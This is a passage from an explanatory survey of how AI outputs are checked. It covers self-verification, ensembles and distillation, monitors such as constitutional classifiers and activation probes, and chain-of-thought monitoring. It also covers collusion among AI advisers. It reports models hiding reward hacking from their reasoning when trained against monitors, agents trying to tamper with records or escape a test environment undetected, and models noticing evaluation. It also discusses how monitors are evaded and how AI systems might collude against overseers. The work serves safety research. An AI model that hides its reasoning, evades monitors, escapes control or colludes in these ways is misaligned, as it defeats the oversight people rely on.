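Shared mistakes are one explanation, and the gains did shrink as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike. Another is that some models had already checked their work while solving the problem, which left less for a separate check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

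The averages for other families also include solvers much weaker than the checker, and the errors of weaker solvers may be easier to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 was better at finding its own errors than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using a checker from a different family does not always help.

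*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better on its own than Claude reviewing its own work.

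Claude was looking for planted errors rather than its own mistakes, so the experiment may understate the value of a different reviewer. Song also could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

The same model can still be a useful checker if the check gives it new information. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Comparing several attempts shows where they disagree, and looking up one disputed claim can turn up evidence that every attempt missed. The solver had the same tools but no particular reason to use them on that claim.

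### Combinations that no member can match

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that voting can do more than average out mistakes in robust learning, where a classifier must be right about each example and every permitted alteration of it, such as a road sign with a few changed pixels. Suppose three classifiers each misread a third of the possible alterations, and no alteration fools more than one of them. An attacker can then fool any single classifier, but not the majority.

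The theorem concerns a learner that chooses from a fixed class of classifiers. The VC dimension of the class is the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of two labels. If this number is finite, the learner can achieve robustness by repeatedly choosing members that handle the examples that earlier choices failed on, and then taking a majority vote. For some classes, no method that must return a single member can achieve robustness, even when the VC dimension is only 1 and some member is perfectly robust, because the learner cannot reliably identify that member from examples. The vote may need very many examples, since the number in the proof can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

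The voting models learn from the same examples, so none of them needs private information. Their majority vote is also a single function that lies outside the original class, but a larger model could represent it.

Combining copies of one model can have a similar effect. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) describes a designer who can steer a model only roughly with prompts. The model puts a fixed amount of effort into whatever earns the most reward. The paper identifies three ways combining outputs can produce something no single prompt could.

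Combining outputs can overcome a limit on what a model can produce. Suppose a model asked for references always invents some, but invents different ones when the prompt changes. Keeping only the references that appear in the lists from both prompts leaves the real ones. In the paper's notation, the two outputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where the first two positions represent unwanted content and the third represents wanted content. Taking the smaller value in each position gives (0, 0, 1). This method fails if both prompts lead the model to invent the same reference.

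Combining outputs can also produce a mixture that no reward would elicit from a single model. Suppose a designer wants a list of papers, half about economics and half about computer science. A paper on the border between the fields scores 0.6 for each subject, while a paper purely about one subject scores 1 for that subject and 0 for the other. An even mixture of single-subject papers therefore averages 0.5 for each subject, so a model rewarded equally for both picks border papers. The designer can get the intended mixture by requesting a separate list for each subject and merging the two.

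The remaining mechanism, binding set contraction, lets the designer take advantage of a limit on what the model can output. Suppose unwanted content earns more reward than wanted content, but the model can't include it without including at least as much wanted content. No single prompt yields wanted content alone, because adding unwanted content always earns more. But if two prompts produce outputs with different unwanted content, the outputs still share the wanted part, and the designer can extract it by comparing them.

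Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that a combination can add to what prompts can elicit only if it uses at least one of these mechanisms. Overcoming a limit on what the model can produce is always enough, but the basic forms of the other two are not. They also built examples of all three with GPT models that generated lists of references. The benefit comes from using several prompts and a rule for combining the results, so one set of weights and an ordinary program are enough.

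### Distilling a combination into one model

When a combination of models gives better answers than its members, developers can often distil it into a single model that imitates the combination. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained ten networks of the same size for speech recognition and averaged their predictions. A single network of that size, trained on the averaged predictions, kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy. If the combination computes a more complex function than its members do, as a robust majority vote may, the single model might have to be larger than they are.

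Distillation can also move knowledge between models. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on the small models' answers. The small models averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5%. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions of the larger models on the true answers. These versions still got some test questions wrong that the small models got right. The larger models trained on the small models' answers got 42% of those questions right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the small models, though some of it could be lucky guessing. The larger models improved more when they and the small models had initially made different mistakes.

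How closely the distilled model matches the combination depends on its training, and it also learns the mistakes that the members shared. Because it gives one verdict instead of several, an overseer who has only this model cannot look for disagreements to investigate and has to rely on the model's own indications of uncertainty.

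## A monitor watching a policy

A monitor provides a second check on the policy by watching it work and alerting an overseer when something looks suspicious. It doesn't improve the policy's answers. Its value for safety depends on how often it catches harm when the policy has already failed, which can't be measured by testing the monitor alone.

### From evidence to alarm

Suppose an AI agent has to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. The final output looks fine because the program now passes, but the record of the agent's actions includes a change to the test file. Its chain of thought, the text it writes before acting, may contain a plan to change the tests. Its activations, the numbers the network computes internally for every token, may show a pattern associated with cheating even if the text never mentions it.

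A monitor can use any of this evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and reasoning. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving.

The monitor scores the evidence and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms, which soon outnumber the real ones when harm is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it raises 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

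Developers therefore often put a cheap monitor first and send only what it flags to a more expensive one. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with detectors that read activations. Above them are a model that reviews the flagged material, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people. The activation detectors check every token the model produces, according to *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough?*

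An alarm prevents harm only if a response follows in time. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists automated safeguards and human review as the usual responses. In one Anthropic test, a monitor flagged harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the alarm, so the tester seemed to have defeated the monitor completely. A response can also be much slower and broader. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model whose unwanted behaviour was discovered during monitored use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

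### The miss rate when the policy has failed

Harm gets through when the policy fails and the monitor misses it:

Pr[harm gets through] = Pr[policy fails] × Pr[monitor misses | policy fails]

If the policy produces harmful outputs on 1% of inputs and the monitor misses 10% of those outputs, harm gets through on 0.1% of inputs. If the monitor instead misses 60% of them, harm gets through on 0.6% of inputs, and the monitor has prevented only 40% of the harm.

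Both miss rates can describe the same monitor. Suppose testers collect 1,100 harmful requests, 1,000 plainly worded and 100 disguised. The monitor misses 50 of the plain requests and 60 of the disguised ones, so its overall miss rate is 110 in 1,100, or 10%. The policy has been trained to refuse every plain request and complies only with disguised ones, so all its failures are among the disguised requests, where the monitor's miss rate is 60%.

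Correlated errors between the two models would have the same effect, but this example doesn't require them to share data or weights. Good safety training removes the failures that are easy to recognise, so the ones that remain tend to be harder for any monitor to catch. Improving the policy may therefore raise the monitor's miss rate on the policy's failures, even while total harm falls.

Published figures sometimes allow a rough estimate of the conditional rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude on kinds of jailbreak attempts that were not in its monitors' training data. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the system with monitors refused over 95%. So 86% of attempts got past the model alone, and fewer than 5% got past the full system. If the monitors made no difference to attempts that the model already refused, they missed at most 5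 in 86 of its failures, or about 6%. This estimate applies to outsiders attacking a model, and is only weak evidence about a model that is itself trying to avoid detection.

Estimating a monitor's miss rate directly requires failures found by other means. AISI built a monitor to count how often models cheat in its evaluations, and estimated the miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of the known examples and flags 40 new cases, dividing 40 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 50 cases in all. The true number could be higher, because the known examples may be easier to catch.

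### Classifiers that read the conversation

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built a pair of monitors to stop users from extracting dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons. They began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules defining what is permitted. A language model then wrote harmful and harmless examples based on these rules, and the researchers fine-tuned other language models to tell them apart.

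One of these classifiers reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the response as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. In an early test, 405 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. A later version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

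The two separate classifiers could miss a harmful response, because a response can look harmless without the prompt that gives it its meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. To reduce compute, they first added a smaller classifier that passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one, then replaced the smaller classifier with a detector that reads the policy's activations.

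To compare the systems, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost of monitoring, with the original pair as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
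| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation detector, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. The evidence on robustness is weaker because successful attacks were rare. If the last system were no more robust than the one above it, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, with a nearly even chance of finding at most one. There is stronger evidence of improvement over the original pair. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three later systems combined, less than half the original rate, although the researchers changed the questions and the payment scheme between some of the tests.

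### Probes that read the policy's activations

The activation detector in the last row is a linear probe. At each token t, it collects the policy's activations from every layer into one long list, aₜ, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results:

score at token t = σ(w·aₜ + b)

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. It averages the sum over 16 tokens before applying σ, so one odd token can't raise the score by itself. It also puts most weight on the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, training would push the probe to give high scores even to the harmless opening of a harmful response.

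The probe needs very little extra computation because it reads activations the policy has already computed. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

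In the full system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The final score is a weighted combination of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). The system refuses fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. Exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate never reach the classifier, so the escalation threshold has to be low.

Combining the probe with the classifier worked much better than combining two classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of the two classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. So the probe, which depends on the policy's weights, added more independent information than a second language model did. But the probe's errors may still be correlated with the policy's. If nothing in the policy's activations distinguishes a harmful request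 from a harmless one, the policy may comply and the probe will have nothing to detect.

The probe is a strong case for treating the monitor and the policy as one model, because the language model does nearly all of the computation and the probe adds only a few hundred thousand weights. But the policy could not supply the training signal itself, because the probe learned from labels produced by another Claude model that had been fine-tuned as a classifier.

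Google DeepMind used a similar design, a probe followed by a language model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, the probe reads only the user's input, at a single middle layer, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested. Both companies were guarding against misuse by people, and neither tested a policy that learns to evade the probe during training.

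### Whether the policy can monitor itself

Although a probe can get a lot from the policy's own activations, the policy itself would probably be too lenient if asked whether it had done anything wrong. Models were too lenient with their own wrong answers in *Verification Mirage* and with selections labelled as their own in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. An agent that reviews its actions in the same conversation also rereads the reasoning that led to them, which biases it towards approval. Any jailbreak that changed the policy's behaviour is still in the text too, and could affect the review.

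A new conversation removes this handicap without new weights, because the same model can read a record of the actions as if another agent had taken them. But the model still has the habits it learned in training. If training rewarded it for finishing tasks and never for reporting a shortcut, a new conversation doesn't give it a reason to report one.

OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, changes the reward instead. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the answer. Suppose a false answer earns 1 and an honest report earns 0.5. If admitting the fault cancelled the reward for the answer, confessing would lower the model's total from 1 to 0.5. With separate rewards, confessing raises the total from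 1 to 1.5.

This arrangement uses one model, which reports on its own faults. It may catch faults that leave no trace in the output, since the model may have information about a shortcut that no outside reader could see. But a grader still has to decide whether the report is honest. If the grader can't detect a fault, a report that denies it receives the full reward, so training favours denial. The model also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. Shao and colleagues were able to check their proof writer's self-assessments with a separate verifier.

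The table compares six possible monitors by what they keep separate from the policy.

| Monitor | Separate context | Reward for reporting faults | Weights that the policy's training leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, in the same conversation | No | No | No |
| The policy, in a new conversation | Yes | No | No |
| The policy, trained to confess | No | Yes | No |
| A probe on the policy's activations | No | Yes | Only the probe's own |
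| A frozen copy of the policy | Yes | Only with further training | Yes |
| A separately trained classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving the monitor a separate context keeps it from seeing the policy's justifications, but too much separation leaves it with too little evidence to judge the policy. Cunningham and colleagues had to show their classifier the prompt again because it could not interpret the response without it. Presumably this also exposes the classifier to any persuasion in the prompt, and its training on attacks has to counteract that persuasion.

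A monitor can provide all three benefits without any knowledge that the policy lacks, as long as further training of the policy cannot change the monitor's weights. A frozen copy of the policy, fine-tuned to find faults, is enough. Anthropic's arrangement is similar, since its classifier comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model in the same family. But if the copy stays frozen for long, the policy may become much more capable than the model watching it.

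### Training the policy against the monitor

If the monitor's verdict enters the policy's reward, training can teach the policy to evade the monitor, even when the two have separate weights. Suppose honest work gets an average reward of 0.5, and cheating gets 1, minus a penalty of 1 whenever the monitor flags it. A cheating method that the monitor misses 10% of the time gets an average of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is less than honest work gets. But a variant that the monitor misses 60% of the time gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is more. Training will make this variant more common, so the monitor's miss rate on the policy's cheating will rise from 10% towards 60%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

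OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a language model could detect cheating by reading another model's chain of thought. When OpenAI penalised the incriminating thoughts, most of the cheating continued, and the monitored model hid its intentions.

Google has since measured a similar change. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model and in which the reward put pressure on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the change in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them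 unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

A small amount of such training may do little damage, though nobody has established how much is safe. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning and published evidence that this had not harmed monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written by outside safety researchers, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

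Training the policy can also make a probe unreliable. It can't alter the probe's weights w, but it changes the activations the probe reads. Even when training doesn't use the probe, these changes may make its scores inaccurate, so developers may need to refit it to each new version of the policy. If the probe's score is part of the reward, the policy may learn to produce the same behaviour with activations that score lower.

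The simplest precaution is to use the monitor's verdicts only to stop harm or start an investigation, and not to train the model. But developers then can't use the alarms to train away the behaviour they would most like to remove. The precaution is also hard to apply fully. A developer who discards every version of a model that sets off the monitor, and keeps the first that doesn't, is selecting for models that evade the monitor as well as for models that behave well, though more weakly than reinforcement learning would.

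*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to train for readable reasoning without using a monitor. The method rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output, so the reward is higher when a reader could better predict the output from the reasoning. Because the method needs neither labels nor a monitor's verdict, the policy cannot raise its reward by fooling a monitor.

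*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies its method to three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through training to shorten it, one through training against a monitor and one through training on documents. Monitorability improved in all three. It also improved in models whose reasoning had not been degraded, where activation probes and readers of the reasoning both became better at predicting unsafe responses on three benchmarks. The reward concerns only what the reasoning reveals about the output, so it would not obviously make a model disclose an aim that leaves its current output unchanged.

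### Reasoning that models no longer write out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper signed by researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI, describes written reasoning as useful but imperfect and possibly fragile evidence. A network performs only a limited number of sequential steps for each token, so a long calculation normally has to pass through text that the model writes and then reads again. A monitor can therefore read harmful plans as long as they need long calculations.

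*Monitoring Monitorability* supported this view with tests. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain, which suggested they would also be bad at hiding things in it. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but further training after pretraining and longer reasoning both reduced this control.

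By the end of the year, the evidence had changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, so ordinary progress improves unwritten reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning, in contrast to the pattern OpenAI had reported in March.

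*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) adds evidence for the link with perplexity. It finds a strong correlation between published perplexity scores and results on tests of unwritten reasoning. The post also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. This would let the model take more sequential steps before it has to write anything.

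Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems in these tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

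A separate estimate on a broader set of tasks is consistent with this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning. The answer was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but Astra solved so much of the test that the researchers could only narrow it to between 8 minutes and an hour. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra's unwritten reasoning was clearly much better on tasks, such as puzzles, that require serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before.

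Models' greater control over their reasoning is a less direct warning sign. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes it as an open question whether models with more control are harder to monitor.

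Direct measures of monitorability have fallen too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. Google has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. However, when Astra's agents tried to alter their own records or weaken OpenAI's monitoring, their reasoning was still transparent. The independent evaluator METR found no evidence of successful tampering.

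Monitors that read only actions cannot fully make up for the loss. In AISI's weakest simulated test environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, running without its safeguards, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name. Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the relevant one for an overseer worried about a policy that does not refuse. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

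Even these miss rates may not carry over to ordinary use. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. If a policy behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, it may fail on different inputs in ordinary use, and the monitor's miss rate on those failures is unknown.

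## Competition between models with different aims, and collusion

A monitor protects people only if it has a reason to report what it finds. Training or rivalry can provide that reason. If two models have competing aims for the same person, each may gain by exposing claims that help the other, even if neither aims to benefit the person. Economists have worked out when biased advisers will inform a listener in this way. Their results generally assume that the advisers do not collude, and researchers disagree about whether very capable AI systems would.

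### What a listener can learn from biased advisers

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can withhold facts but cannot forge them. A sceptical listener can handle one such adviser by treating silence as bad news. For example, a car seller who won't show the service record probably has a bad one. But the buyer has to know that a record exists and what the seller wants. A listener with rival advisers can do without this knowledge if, for every wrong decision, at least one adviser would prefer the right one and can prove the facts that support it. That adviser will speak up, so even a listener who takes all the evidence at face value will decide correctly.

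Advisers are harder to use when the listener can't verify anything they claim, a situation economists call cheap talk. Suppose a minister must choose a hospital budget between 0 and 100 million. An adviser knows the right amount but always wants 10 million more. If the minister believed every figure, the adviser would add 10 million. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the most this adviser can credibly report is whether the right amount is above or below 30 million. The minister then spends 65 million if it is above and 15 million if it is below. These figures assume that all amounts are equally likely and that losses grow with the square of the error.

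*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that two biased advisers can reveal everything if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the minister also sets a school budget. One adviser wants 10 million too much for hospitals but is unbiased about schools, and the other wants 10 million too much for schools but is unbiased about hospitals. The minister asks each adviser only about the budget on which it is unbiased. A false answer would move that budget away from the amount the adviser wants without affecting the other budget, so both advisers tell the truth.

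The method can also work when the biases overlap. Suppose the first adviser wants 10 million extra for hospitals and the second wants 10 million extra for each budget. The minister asks the first for the right total and the second for the right hospital budget, and gives schools the remainder. The first adviser's answer affects only schools, where it has no bias. The second can raise the hospital budget only by cutting the school budget by the same amount, so it gains nothing. But if both advisers want extra money only for hospitals, no pair of questions of this kind reveals the right hospital budget.

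### When the user's aims lie between those of the models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to conversations with AI models. Each provider commits to a model that behaves in a fixed way. The user knows how the models behave, talks to them and then chooses an action. The models have information the user lacks, and each tries to steer the user toward actions that serve the model's own aims.

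Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to model i. The main condition is that some weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

Apart from a constant, the user's utility must lie within ε of some weighted average of the models' utilities, which means within ε of their convex hull. No single model's utility has to be close to the user's, and nobody needs to know the weights.

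Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and two thirds of patients need A. Each model slightly prefers the right treatment but more strongly prefers its sponsor's drug. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to A's model | Value to B's model | Average of the models |
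|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The average of the models' utilities equals the doctor's utility, so ε is 0. If the doctor always learns the truth, the doctor's utility is 0.6, and the models get 0.7 and 0.5 on average. If neither model provides any information, the doctor prescribes A to everyone, which lowers the doctor's utility to 0.53 and gives B's model 0.23. B's model would do better by revealing the truth, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every outcome in which the doctor gets less than 0.6, because the models' average is then also below 0.6 and at least one of them would gain by revealing the truth.

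Hearing from both models doesn't help the doctor if each model ignores its rival. B's model, acting as though it were the only adviser, would recommend B to everyone who needs it and to half of those who need A. Its recommendations of B would then be right half the time, which is just often enough for the doctor to follow them. A's model would provide no information, because the doctor prescribes A by default. Only two thirds of patients would get the right drug, the same share as with no advice. Collina and colleagues prove the general point using a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs have the same structure. The doctor gets the full benefit only if A's model anticipates and exposes its rival's false recommendations, which raises the payoff of A's model from 0.43 to 0.7.

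### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems about how much the user can lose, in any equilibrium, compared with using a perfectly aligned model. The theorems differ in their assumptions about how the user behaves.

| What the user does | What else must hold | Most the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all the models and makes the best use of their answers | An aligned model could lead the user to the best action | 2ε |
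| Reports beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions, but not always the best | An aligned model could teach the user roughly how good each action is | 2ε, plus terms for estimation errors and imperfect choices |
| Evaluates all the models, then uses only the best one | Nothing | 2ε |

The theorem in the middle row allows for a user who isn't perfectly rational. It applies when the user's information and the models' information are substitutes, meaning that knowing one makes the other less useful. Its explicit bound is far from practical, since even with only two actions and a user who still chooses fairly randomly (a rationality parameter of 10), it requires about 10²⁵ rounds of conversation to keep the estimation terms below 0.1. Real conversations may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

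In the last row, the user ends up with a single model, and the others matter only because they could replace it. If the chosen model served the user badly, a rival could offer a better one, win the user and steer the user's actions towards outcomes it prefers. A comparison that held the chosen model's behaviour fixed would therefore not show the benefit of the additional models. However, the user must be able to tell which model is best, which is often the hard part of overseeing models more capable than their users.

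### Biases that all the models share

The condition fails when every model is biased in the same direction. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and both models value any prescription 0.2 more than the doctor does. No weighted average removes this bias, because the weights can't be negative. The best constant halves the error, which leaves ε at 0.1 and allows the doctor to lose up to 0.2, the whole difference in value between the right drug and the wrong one. Adding more models with the same bias would not help, but adding a model biased against prescribing might.

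One argument for the condition is that developers all aim at the user's values and miss in different directions. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, Collina and colleagues calculate that the condition holds with probability 1 − δ once the number of models exceeds

ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²)

With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this formula shows that 415 models are sufficient, though fewer may be enough. The formula assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful because models from different companies often make the same mistakes without any intent to collude.

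Collina and colleagues tested the condition by treating one set of preferences as the user's and measuring how well a weighted average of models could match it. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under an original prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rephrasings, representing the models. The best weighted average had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single model's. In another test, the user's preferences were average human ratings of films, and the squared error was about 71% lower. On opinion surveys, weighted combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

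These results show that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its members, but they are weaker evidence for the theorems. The experiments measured average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states. A plain average of the film models did worse than the best individual, so their errors did not simply cancel.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem for a single chosen model predicts, and adding a second adviser often improved the user's result a lot. The advisers were tables of payoffs, not language models in conversation, so the calculations confirm what happens if the players reach an equilibrium but don't show whether trained models would reach one.

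### Why advisers might strike a deal

In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its strategy alone, but two advisers may gain by changing together. In the example with hospitals and schools, each adviser reports on the budget that the other wants to increase. They could agree to overstate both figures by 5 million. The table gives each adviser's loss, which is the sum of the squared differences (in millions) between each budget and the amount the adviser wants for it.

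| Reports | Hospital adviser's loss | School adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 100 | 100 |
| Both overstate | 50 | 50 |
| Only the hospital adviser overstates | 125 | 25 |
| Only the school adviser overstates | 25 | 125 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both advisers are better off under the deal than if both told the truth, but each would do best by breaking it while the other keeps it. If they advise only once and can't make binding promises, both break the deal and the minister learns the truth.

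Repeated play can sustain the deal. Suppose each adviser will overstate for as long as the other does and tell the truth forever after a breach. A breach leaves an adviser 25 better off in the current round but 50 worse off in every later one. If the chance of another round is always q, the expected number of later rounds is q/(1 − q), so keeping the deal is worthwhile when 50q/(1 − q) is at least 25, which means q must be at least one third. Advisers who expect to meet again can therefore collude with only the threat to stop colluding as enforcement.

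Programs that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without repeated interaction. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then any small difference in the code would prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible rule, which is to cooperate if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate in return. Two programs with this rule cooperate in a single round, even if their code differs. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. The statement that both programs cooperate meets this condition, because if it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

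The doctor's two models have nothing to gain from a deal of this kind. When the user's utility is exactly a weighted average of the models' utilities, telling the truth already gives the highest possible average, so no other outcome is better for both. The two budget advisers do not meet this condition, since the average of their utilities is highest when each budget is 5 million too large. A shared bias therefore weakens the guarantee from competition and gives the models a reason to collude. The doctor's models could have such a bias if both also had a goal other than prescriptions, such as avoiding replacement.

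### The argument that many systems would act as one

Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably coordinate well enough to behave as a single agent, even if people set them against each other. He argued that people could not take part in this coordination, because they can't reason reliably about the systems' code. Suppose one system designs a machine and another checks the design, and the two have different hidden aims. The designer could commit to sharing whatever it gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, approving a dangerous design may serve its aims better than reporting the danger.

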